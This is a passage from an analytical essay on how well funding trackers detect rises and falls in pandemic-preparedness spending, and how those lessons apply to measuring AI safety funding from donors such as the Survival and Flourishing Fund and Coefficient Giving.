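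| 2023 | 1,487 | 0 | 1,487 |

After Ebola spread through West Africa, the total nearly tripled in a year. It then fell by 59% in 2016. By 2017 it was 73% below its peak and lower than before the surge.

Regular funding fell in 2015, at the height of the Ebola panic, and kept falling until 2017, because a Defense Department programme against biological threats shrank from $320 million in 2014 to $176 million. Regular funding for the two civilian agencies, USAID and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), stayed at around $130 million a year until it started to grow in 2018. KFF attributes part of the CDC's increase in 2020 to the approaching end of its Ebola money.

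COVID-19 had a larger effect on base funding. The emergency money was gone by 2022, but the total fell only 26% that year because the base almost doubled. By 2023 the base was 2.8 times its 2020 level. That includes a planned $250 million, not yet approved by Congress, for the Pandemic Fund, an international preparedness fund. KFF's figures date from 2023, so they can't show whether the higher base lasted.

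The table also makes the drop in funding after Ebola look faster than it probably was, because it records money when Congress approves it. The CDC had until the end of fiscal year 2019 to use its $597 million of Ebola money. Spreading that evenly over the five years reduces the fall between 2015 and 2017 from 73% to 44%.

Less data is available for the 2009 flu pandemic. An older edition, KFF's *The US Government and Global Health Security*, puts funding at $390 million in 2006 and $402 million in 2017, so the pandemic seems to have had no lasting effect on this budget. The newer edition gives $364 million for 2017, so figures from the two editions should not be joined into one series.

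### Thirty years of preparedness aid

Aid from all donors shows a similar pattern, though there are fewer yearly figures. IHME's *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness* charts preparedness aid since 1990 and notes increases in 2010, after the flu pandemic, and in 2014 and 2015, after Ebola. It prints only one yearly amount, $374 million for 2019. Since the chart's scale stops at $400 million, the earlier peaks were probably not much higher than the 2019 figure. If so, preparedness aid was close to its record just before COVID-19 and doesn't appear to have been neglected relative to the field's usual low funding.

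An earlier study cited by Micah and colleagues shows a much sharper surge, with aid for epidemic preparedness and response rising from $180 million in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015, then falling to $480 million in 2017. The 2017 figure was less than half the 2015 peak but still 2.7 times the 2013 level. The 2015 figure is more than double the top of IHME's scale, probably because it includes more of the money spent fighting Ebola.

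IHME staff writing for Think Global Health estimated that preparedness aid totaled $6.5 billion from 1990 to 2021, less than 1% of all health aid. Micah and colleagues estimate that $1.8 billion of preparedness aid came in 2020 and 2021. Together, these estimates imply an average of about $157 million a year from 1990 to 2019 and $900 million a year in 2020 and 2021.

Over the same two years, donors gave $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19, 21 times what they gave for pandemic preparedness. Micah and colleagues find that preparedness aid reached 12.2% of a G20 expert panel's target, while response aid reached 252.2% of it.

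The panel wanted an extra $15 billion a year for five years, but both of those percentages match two years of aid divided by one year's target. Against two years of the target, they would be 6.1% and 126%. The target was for preparedness, so the second percentage doesn't mean that the response got more money than it needed. The comparison does show that donors funded the response to a pandemic much more readily than prevention.

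It is harder to say how quickly the response money declined. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, by Fan, Kim and colleagues, uses a later IHME database to put COVID-19 health support at $91.6 billion from 2020 to 2023. Subtracting the $37.8 billion for 2020 and 2021 would leave $53.8 billion for 2022 and 2023, which would mean that support rose. More likely, the later database has higher figures for 2020 and 2021 or counts more kinds of support.

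IHME's estimate of all health aid in 2021 also rose between editions, from $67.4 billion to $80 billion. Some of the increase is inflation, since the editions use different years' prices.

### Does the regular budget follow the same cycle?

Federal spending inside the United States looks much steadier. The Fox News analysis of the *Health Security* counts shows between $10 billion and $12 billion a year from 2010 to 2018, a period that includes the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. Watson and Watson put the 2017 total at $12.9 billion, but their figure includes the nuclear and chemical programmes that Fox News left out. Without those programmes, it would be about $10 billion, at the bottom of the range.

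A steady total can still hide neglect. Inflation of 2% a year would have cut the buying power of a level budget by about 15% over those eight years. Individual programmes can shrink while others grow. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that the CDC's funding for prevention and preparedness fell between 2011 and 2020, while prevention funding at the National Institutes of Health generally rose.

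The Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals get ready for disasters, shows how slow the decline can be. According to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, its yearly budget fell from $515 million in 2003 to $275.5 million in 2020. This 47% cut averages only 3.6% a year, which would be easy to miss in any single budget. In 2020 Congress then approved more than $130 billion for hospitals and other health providers in one relief law, about 470 times the program's budget that year.

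Emergency money comes and goes much faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* covers programmes that include most of the federal health department. Those programmes received only limited emergency money in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and generally none in 2026.

Panic and neglect therefore describes supplemental funding well, but base funding less well. The regular budget for preparedness abroad barely changed in response to Ebola and then grew a great deal after COVID-19, while funding for the hospital programme declined for 17 years through several outbreaks. Someone who saw only the totals in KFF's table would conclude that the United States lost interest after 2015, even though the two civilian agencies' regular funding was about to rise.

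### Response money labelled as preparedness

Trackers often can't separate spending on preparing for an outbreak from spending on responding to one. Micah and colleagues define preparedness aid to include protective equipment and the hiring of extra staff in an emergency. Some of the rise in preparedness aid after an outbreak could therefore be spending on the response.

The problem is larger in Georgetown's data. Robertson and colleagues found more than $165 billion of aid for preparedness and related work from 2016 to 2022, or about $24 billion a year. Immunisation's share of that aid rose from 15% in 2021 to 40% in 2022, which they link to COVID-19 vaccination, while funding for the other leading capacities stayed largely consistent. If all other funding had stayed exactly level, the vaccination campaign would have raised the 2022 total 42% above 2021's.

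Georgetown's data show little sign of a cycle outside immunisation. But the analysis starts just after the Ebola peak and ends before most of the decline after COVID-19.

The purpose of funding can also change later. In 2018 and 2019 Congress redirected $138 million of unspent Ebola response money to preparedness programmes. KFF reasonably counts it in those years, because that is when its purpose changed. Anyone who had already counted it as Ebola response in 2015 would have to subtract it from that year to avoid counting it twice.

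### Missing baselines and overlapping agencies

Few countries measure their preparedness spending, so most can't tell how much it rose or fell after a crisis. More than 100 countries have had a Joint External Evaluation, which gives them scores but no budget. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness treats these evaluations as a starting point for working out what countries need to pay for.

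Global estimates have the same gap. The World Bank and WHO estimated that $3.1 billion was available for national preparedness and response and $1.2 billion for global work. Micah and colleagues couldn't tell which years those figures covered, so they are of little use as a baseline.

Pandemic work in the United States is hard to count because many offices share it. Lutter (2024), in *Are U.S. Health Agencies Prepared for the Next Pandemic?*, counts 15 divisions of the health department working towards a single objective on emergencies. The CDC alone has four to six major units that could help in a pandemic, but none works only on pandemics, so anyone compiling totals has to decide how much of each unit to include.

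Budget requests can add to the confusion. For 2024, the White House requested $4.27 billion for the health department's main preparedness office and, separately, $20 billion that four agencies could share over five years. Spread evenly, the second request would come to $4 billion a year, more than a third of the yearly total in the Fox News analysis. Entering all $20 billion in 2024 would have shown a sharp rise in funding that Congress had not yet voted on.

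### Spending and readiness

Even a perfect spending series would be weak evidence of whether a country was ready. Think Global Health describes research that found no meaningful link between countries' results during COVID-19 and traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity. Trust in government was more closely related to infections and vaccine uptake. Laboratories and stockpiles can still be useful, but a doubling of the budget doesn't show that protection has doubled.

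Official targets don't fill the gap. Lutter notes that the US health department aimed to license three new drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures a year when it had averaged 5.5. The CDC's target for training foreign disease investigators counts everyone who has graduated since the programme began, so the total could keep rising even if the programme trained half as many people a year, and it wouldn't fall if the programme closed.

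Lutter wants agencies to estimate how much each increase in funding would reduce the expected harm from pandemics. Such estimates would be very uncertain, because they depend on the chance of a pandemic and on how well the preparations work. They would still address the effect of funding, which spending totals don't measure.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Health aid has now fallen below its level before COVID-19. EATG's *Funding for lifesaving global health programs forecasted to reach 15-year low* cites IHME figures showing a fall from $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025. IHME expects aid to fall to $36 billion by 2030 if policies don't change. Healthcare Digital's *Global Health Funding 'Facing Post-Pandemic Challenges'* gives an earlier IHME figure of $64 billion for 2023, so probably less than half of the fall since 2021 had happened by then.

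The last part of the decline was abrupt. Think Global Health's *State of Global Health Funding* (2025) reports that American funding fell by more than $9 billion, or 67%, in 2025. France, Germany and the UK had also cut aid or announced cuts by mid-2025, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025).

Several estimates of the cuts appeared quickly, but they measure different things:

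| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHME | July 2025 | All health aid, 2024 to 2025 | 21% |
| Lenz and colleagues | October 2025 | Governments' direct health aid, 2025 | 19–33% |
| KFF | January 2026 | State Department global health budget, 2025 to 2026 | 6% |
| OECD | June 2026 | Governments' direct health aid, 2024 to 2026 | 29–46% |

IHME published its estimate about six months after the Trump administration announced its cuts. Its director, Christopher Murray, called the work "particularly challenging" in CSIS's *The CommonHealth Live! on Financing Global Health in 2025*. *A paradigm shift in global health and multilateral funding* (Lenz, Varkonyi and colleagues, 2025) gives a range wide enough to include IHME's figure. OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) covers a second year of cuts, so its larger fall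 doesn't mean the earlier estimates were too low.

Data were also slow to arrive during the COVID-19 surge. Some of IHME's usual sources didn't yet cover 2020, so its researchers added other databases, including the UN's record of humanitarian payments, to estimate that year's response aid. *Tracking development assistance for health and for COVID-19*, published in 2021, estimates it at $13.7 billion.

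These fast estimates cover health aid as a whole, and preparedness is such a small share that it could have doubled or halved in 2025 without visibly changing the total. KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026) later provided more specific evidence. It lists global health security among the areas that Congress cut. The law also lowered the maximum contribution to an emergency reserve for outbreaks from $70 million to $20 million.

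The American figures show how much the choice of stage can matter. Congress kept the State Department's global health budget for 2025 level at about $10 billion, and later cancelled $500 million of global health money. IHME estimated that American health aid fell by two-thirds the same year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same programmes, but the gap is probably mainly because the government left much of the money Congress had voted unspent. A tracker based on those votes would have missed almost all of the largest cut in the series.

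The $500 million also affects the size of the cut for 2026. KFF leaves it out when it reports a 6% cut. If all of it came from the 2025 budget, the cut would be only about 1%.

Lenz and colleagues blame these cuts on pressure on public finances, conflicts and changes in donors' priorities, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that funding falls because people forget the last outbreak. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda were in the middle of an Ebola outbreak, yet the OECD projected that their health aid would fall by 47% and 54% respectively. Almost 80% of the money for preparedness and response in low-income countries comes from abroad. If that share applied to the Democratic Republic of Congo and its preparedness aid also fell by 47%, the country would lose about 37% of its preparedness funding unless it found other sources.

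The next few years may be harder to track. For 2027, the White House proposed scrapping the separate accounts for different diseases and gave no amounts by programme area, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State*. A House bill for the CDC keeps global health funding at $693 million but moves money for HIV, tuberculosis and measles into a new line called "Global Emerging Infectious Diseases", according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*. If the bill passes, anyone who identifies preparedness programmes by name could report a surge in 2027 that is mostly existing funding for HIV and tuberculosis.

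## Detecting a rise or fall in AI safety resources

AI safety totals are even easier to distort than pandemic budgets, because the person compiling them can move money between categories without legislation. Anyone who claims that the totals rose or fell first has to rule out a change in how they were counted.

### What the data need

The definition of AI safety has to stay the same from year to year, or the compiler has to publish one year's figures under both the old definition and the new one.

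The list of funders and employers, which statisticians would call a panel, should stay the same too. A compiler who learns in 2026 of a fund that has been giving since 2023 should either add its earlier grants or leave it out of the comparison. But a fixed panel misses new donors, and it would show a decline if they took over from established funders, so it makes sense to publish two totals, one for the panel and one for every known funder.

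People who compile these estimates need to save each year's dataset before revising it, especially for headcount, because estimating past staff numbers from later data hides cuts. They also need to adjust funding for inflation, ideally with an index of researchers' pay.

Small changes in estimated totals mean little without an error range. Suppose each year's total could be wrong by 20% in either direction. If the errors in two years are unrelated, the change between them could be wrong by about 28% (the square root of 20² + 20²), so an apparent fall of 25% might not be real. Errors that repeat every year distort the trend less. An estimate that misses the same 30% of the money every year will be too low, but it will still show the correct percentage change.

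### Change-point detection with ten data points

Change-point detection uses statistical methods to find the date when a series started to behave differently. A simple version splits a series of yearly growth rates at every possible date and compares average growth before and after each split. It keeps the split that fits the data best, then shuffles the growth rates thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a split that fits as well.

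The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a short enough history to do this by hand. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* preserves a copy of the fund's chart, which shows yearly totals from 2019 to 2025 of $2 million, $5 million, $20 million, $16 million, $33 million, $41 million and $35 million. The annual growth rates are 150%, 300%, −20%, 106%, 24% and −15%. The obvious split is after 2021. Growth averaged 225% up to then and 24% afterwards, and both early rates are higher than all four later ones.

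That is weak evidence of a slowdown, even though it looks like a clear one. If you put six different numbers in random order, there is a 36% chance that you can split the sequence so that every number before the split is higher than every number after it.

Ten yearly totals give nine growth rates, and the chance of such a clean split falls only to 25%. Ignoring splits that leave a single year on one side lowers the chance to below 10%, still above the 5% limit researchers usually set. The test then also needs two years of data after a fall to detect it.

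These calculations use only the order of the growth rates. A test that also uses their size can detect a very large fall sooner, but only if the total doesn't normally vary much. The total varies more when one funder dominates. Suppose each funder's giving typically varies by 50% from year to year, independently of the others. With ten equal funders, much of this variation cancels out, and the total varies by about 16%. If one funder supplies 69% of the money, as Coefficient Giving did in 2025 by its own figures, and nine others share the rest equally, the total varies by about 35%. A halving of the total would be about three times the usual variation with ten equal funders, but less than one and a half times with one dominant funder.

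Monthly totals would give more observations but not much more information. Coefficient committed about a third of its expected 2026 total in August alone.

### A cut that takes two years to arrive

Even a perfect test needs the right column of data. Take the commitments of Coefficient Giving for 2024 to 2026: $168 million, $351 million and an expected $1 billion. Suppose that the funder then cuts back to $500 million a year, and that its grantees spend every grant evenly over three years, starting in the year of the commitment. In millions of dollars:

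| Year | Commitments | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 506 |
| 2027 | 500 | 617 |
| 2028 | 500 | 667 |
| 2029 | 500 | 500 |

Spending in 2026 is a third of the commitments made in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, or $506 million (56 + 117 + 333). Spending in 2027 no longer includes the 2024 commitments but adds a third of the new $500 million, so it rises by $111 million even though commitments halve that year. Spending doesn't fall until 2029.

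Spending would fall in 2027 only if new commitments were below $168 million, the amount dropping out that year. If Coefficient stopped making grants, spending would still be $450 million in 2027, 11% less than in 2026. It would then fall to $333 million in 2028 and zero in 2029.

Commitments therefore give early warning of a change in spending, which is what affects the field directly. Organisations would probably react before 2029, though, because a director who hears that renewals will be smaller can stop hiring while the organisation still has money.

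A fall in commitments can also overstate the fall in spending. In this example, commitments fall by half, but spending in 2029 is almost the same as in 2026, though with 3% inflation it would buy about 10% less. Much of the 2026 peak was money for later years. A funder that switches from one-year to three-year grants will produce the same kind of peak and fall without changing its support.

### The FTX Future Fund

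The clearest collapse in AI safety funding so far came in 2022. The FTX Future Fund launched in February, and its staff resigned on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. McAleese estimates that the fund made $32 million in AI safety grants, counting only grants up to 1 August because many of those made in the three months before the bankruptcy had to be returned.

A yearly series would have shown the fund's collapse more than a year after the news. The fund opened and closed within one calendar year, so it would have added $32 million to that year's total. The loss would have appeared only in the 2023 total, which nobody could have published before early 2024.

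Other funders would also have hidden part of the missing $32 million in a combined total. SFF's chart rises by $17 million between 2022 and 2023, which would offset about half of it, although some of SFF's money went to other causes.

The $32 million was uncertain for years afterwards. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarises a Reuters report that some university researchers never received the money promised to them, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. In *Funding from FTX*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it had spent little of its grant, set the money aside, and returned it to the bankruptcy estate in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The estate had until November 2024 to file claims against grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* concludes that most grantees the estate hadn't pursued by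 then should be safe.

An accurate figure for 2022 was therefore impossible until the end of 2024, and there still doesn't seem to be a public total of what recipients returned. Anyone compiling the data should subtract a returned grant from 2022 and keep the older version of the dataset. Entering the repayment as a negative amount in 2024 would create a dip in a year when that funder no longer existed.

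People in the field hear about a sudden failure like this within days, so no statistical test is needed to detect it. The series is more useful afterwards, for measuring how much money disappeared and checking whether anyone replaced it.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's missing year

SFF's AI safety grants seem to have fallen and then recovered, the kind of change a tracker ought to catch. McAleese put them at about $30 million in 2023 and $13.2 million in 2024, and the funder bulletin lists $35 million for 2025. Together, these figures show a 56% fall followed by a 165% rise.

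Most of the apparent cut in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants from 2023 to 2024 disappears once all of its grants are included. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds for 2023, totalling $42.3 million, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. The main round in 2024 came to $19.9 million.

But in 2024 the fund also started giving money in other ways. It ran a $4.1 million round for hardware that could enforce rules on how AI chips are used, and it set up a small committee to make grants without waiting for applications. The grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* total $16.6 million for 2024, including $4 million for the Montreal research institute Mila. Most of the $16.6 million went to work on AI. The new channels made up for 92% of the drop in the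 main rounds.

In millions of dollars, for all causes:

| What is included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rounds, without Lightspeed | 32.7 | 19.9 | 34.9 |
| Main rounds, hardware round and committee, without Lightspeed | 32.7 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| All of these, with Lightspeed | 42.3 | 40.6 | 34.9 |
| All of these, without matching pledges | 42.3 | 40.6 | 25.2 |

SFF's funding in 2024 fell by 39%, rose by 24% or fell by 4%, depending on what is included. The 4% fall, which includes everything, is the best guide to what recipients could receive. SFF's own chart shows a rise, apparently because it leaves Lightspeed out of 2023.

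The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $9.7 million of matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise money elsewhere. Without those pledges, the 2025 figure is 38% below the 2024 figure. The fund lists no committee grants for 2025 and warns that recent ones may be missing, so a delay in publication could explain part of this fall.

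Inconsistent classification also adds some false growth. McAleese counted 66% of the main round in 2024 as AI safety, while *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted 86% in 2025. AI funding from the main rounds rises by 127% if each year uses its own share, but by 76% if both years use the same share.

Counting grants by donor gives yet another total. Tallinn (2025) reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, about $10 million more than the fund's total. He had promised at least $42 million, which he calculated as 20,000 times the year's lowest price for the cryptocurrency ether. A crash in ether would have reduced the promised amount without any change in his interest in AI safety. The five-year promise ended in 2024, so a series based on pledges would have dropped to zero in 2025 even though Tallinn kept giving.

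Anyone who used the fund's forecast for the newest year would also have wrongly reported a flat or falling budget almost every time. All seven rounds with totals announced since late 2022 exceeded the fund's estimates, although one did so only because of the Lightspeed money. For 2025, the fund expected $10 million to $20 million but recommended over $34 million.

### Is the 2026 rise real?

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the funder bulletin's sum for 2026, so an obvious check is to take it out and see whether the rise survives. The table makes a series of deductions, each on top of the previous ones, in millions of dollars:

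| Version | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funders | 566 | 1,852 | 3.3 |
| Remove Coefficient Giving | 157 | 852 | 5.4 |
| Remove its main donor's gifts through other funds | 157 | 818 | 5.2 |
| Remove the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis | 157 | 468 | 3.0 |
| Hold Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 level | 157 | 258 | 1.6 |

Growth looks faster without Coefficient, but this is weak evidence of a broad boom because most of the remaining 2026 money consists of estimates, targets and an upper limit. The last two rows exclude these figures.

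The last row is probably too pessimistic. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and old grants are unlikely to account for all of that. The OpenAI Foundation is also a new funder, so its money counts as growth for the field once it reaches safety organisations.

The entry for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the firmest basis because the round is finished. SFF announced a total of $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. Of that, $29 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor. The other $35 million or so came from Tallinn and is almost exactly what SFF recommended in 2025.

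Commitments from other funders have therefore probably grown, by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to five. The best-documented part of the rise comes from Moskovitz's money. If he decided to give less, Coefficient and a large part of SFF's round would shrink together, so a panel that listed them as separate funders would make the field look more diversified than it is.

### Growth compared with AI spending

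Safety funding can rise and still fall further behind AI companies' spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and that this spending has since grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has tripled each year. Coefficient's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. The 2026 increase would almost match OpenAI's growth rate but fall well short of Anthropic's.

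The table compares Coefficient's commitments with Anthropic's computing, in millions of dollars. The Anthropic figures for 2024 and 2026 assume fourfold growth.

| Year | Coefficient's commitments | Anthropic's computing | Commitments as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 1,700 | 10% |
| 2025 | 351 | 6,800 | 5% |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 27,200 | 4% |

The share more than halves during the fastest growth in Coefficient's history. The combined giving of every funder in the bulletin would also fall as a share of Anthropic's computing costs, from 8% in 2025 to 7% in 2026, even if every target and estimate in the 2026 column came true.

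Safety funding may not need to grow as fast as computing. Much of Anthropic's computing serves customers, and inventing a method for detecting deception doesn't cost twice as much when twice as many people use the model. But experiments on larger models cost more, and independent researchers have less time to study each model if companies release them faster.

The comparison should also include companies' own safety work. If Anthropic kept using about 6% of its research computing for safety, its safety computing would grow as fast as its research computing. Safety work as a whole could then keep pace with AI while donor-funded work fell behind. A single total would not show this shift towards researchers whose employers build the models.

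Both measures are therefore worth publishing. Inflation-adjusted funding shows whether donors lost interest after a crisis. The ratio shows whether safety work is keeping up, and it can fall for years even if no one loses interest.

### A minimal yearly tracker

One person working part-time could run a tracker modeled on the pandemic trackers. It would follow about 15 funders and 100 employers under the narrow definition, with company spending on a separate row. The hours below are rough guesses that assume 600 grants a year and ten minutes per grant. The four bulletin funders with known counts made close to 600 grants in 2025.

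| Task | Pandemic model | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the definition and rules for borderline cases | Fixed categories in the *Health Security* counts | 20 |
| Record each grant's date, amount, length, recipient and original donor | IHME's separation of donors from the agencies that pass money on | 100 |
| Have a second person label a fifth of the grants again | Pandemic PACT's double-checking | 20 |
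| Save staff lists on the same day each year and count them | None | 50 |
| Enter government budgets, with one-off money separate | KFF's base and emergency columns | 40 |
| Collect company figures | None | 20 |
| Archive the dataset, publish it and handle corrections | Pandemic PACT's frozen copy | 50 |
| **Total** | | **300** |

That is about two months of full-time work. At $75 an hour, it would cost $22,500 a year, or 0.004% of what the bulletin's funders gave in 2025. The first edition might take twice as long, because someone would have to redo the 2024 and 2025 estimates using the same rules.

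The second person's labels would provide part of the error range. If the two people disagreed about 10% of the money, a 5% change in the total wouldn't be worth reporting. The tracker would still need a separate allowance for unpublished grants.

Recording when each grant ends also makes it possible to calculate a renewal rate, which is the share of organisations with grants ending that year that received a new one. A switch to longer grants doesn't distort this rate, and one huge grant barely affects it. There would be little reason to worry if commitments fell by half but 90% of expiring grants were renewed, whereas a fall in the renewal rate to 50% would leave many organisations in trouble even if a few large grants kept total commitments high.

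A warning rule fixed in advance would probably work better than formal change-point detection. For example, the tracker could issue a warning whenever both panel commitments and the renewal rate fell by more than their error ranges. If each edition came out in March, the hypothetical 2027 cut could trigger a warning in March 2028, while spending was still rising. A test that needed two years of data after the change could not detect the cut until March 2029, when spending would already be falling. The rule would sometimes give false alarms, but checking one would mostly mean asking a few funders what had happened.

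Keeping the tracker going would be harder than paying for it. Georgetown's pandemic data stop in 2022, and an AI safety tracker that stopped after four years couldn't detect much. Running it for ten years would cost $225,000 at these rates. The most likely funder is Coefficient, whose giving would dominate the results. It would therefore be better if several donors shared the cost and none of them could delay an edition.

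### Money is not progress

Some people will object that none of this measures whether AI is getting safer. Coefficient Giving makes a similar point about its own figures. It says it aims to make progress rather than move money, and expects to keep rejecting good proposals in favour of its most important bets. It treats the dollar amounts as a sign that it is finding more projects worth funding.

Even that interpretation needs care, because Coefficient has also changed how it approves grants. Most now need active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated them. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. A rise in its commitments could therefore come from better projects, faster decisions or more grantmakers, and a fall could mean that several experienced grantmakers had left.

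Staff numbers have the same weakness. If an organisation used AI agents to do twice the research with half the people, a tracker would record a decline.

The objection is right about what the numbers mean, but it isn't a reason to stop collecting them. Preparedness spending is a poor guide to how well a country will cope with a pandemic, but governments still need to know when money for laboratories has run out. A donor could learn from a funding tracker that 40 safety organisations had lost their grants, but would have to look at what those organisations had been doing to find out whether that mattered.
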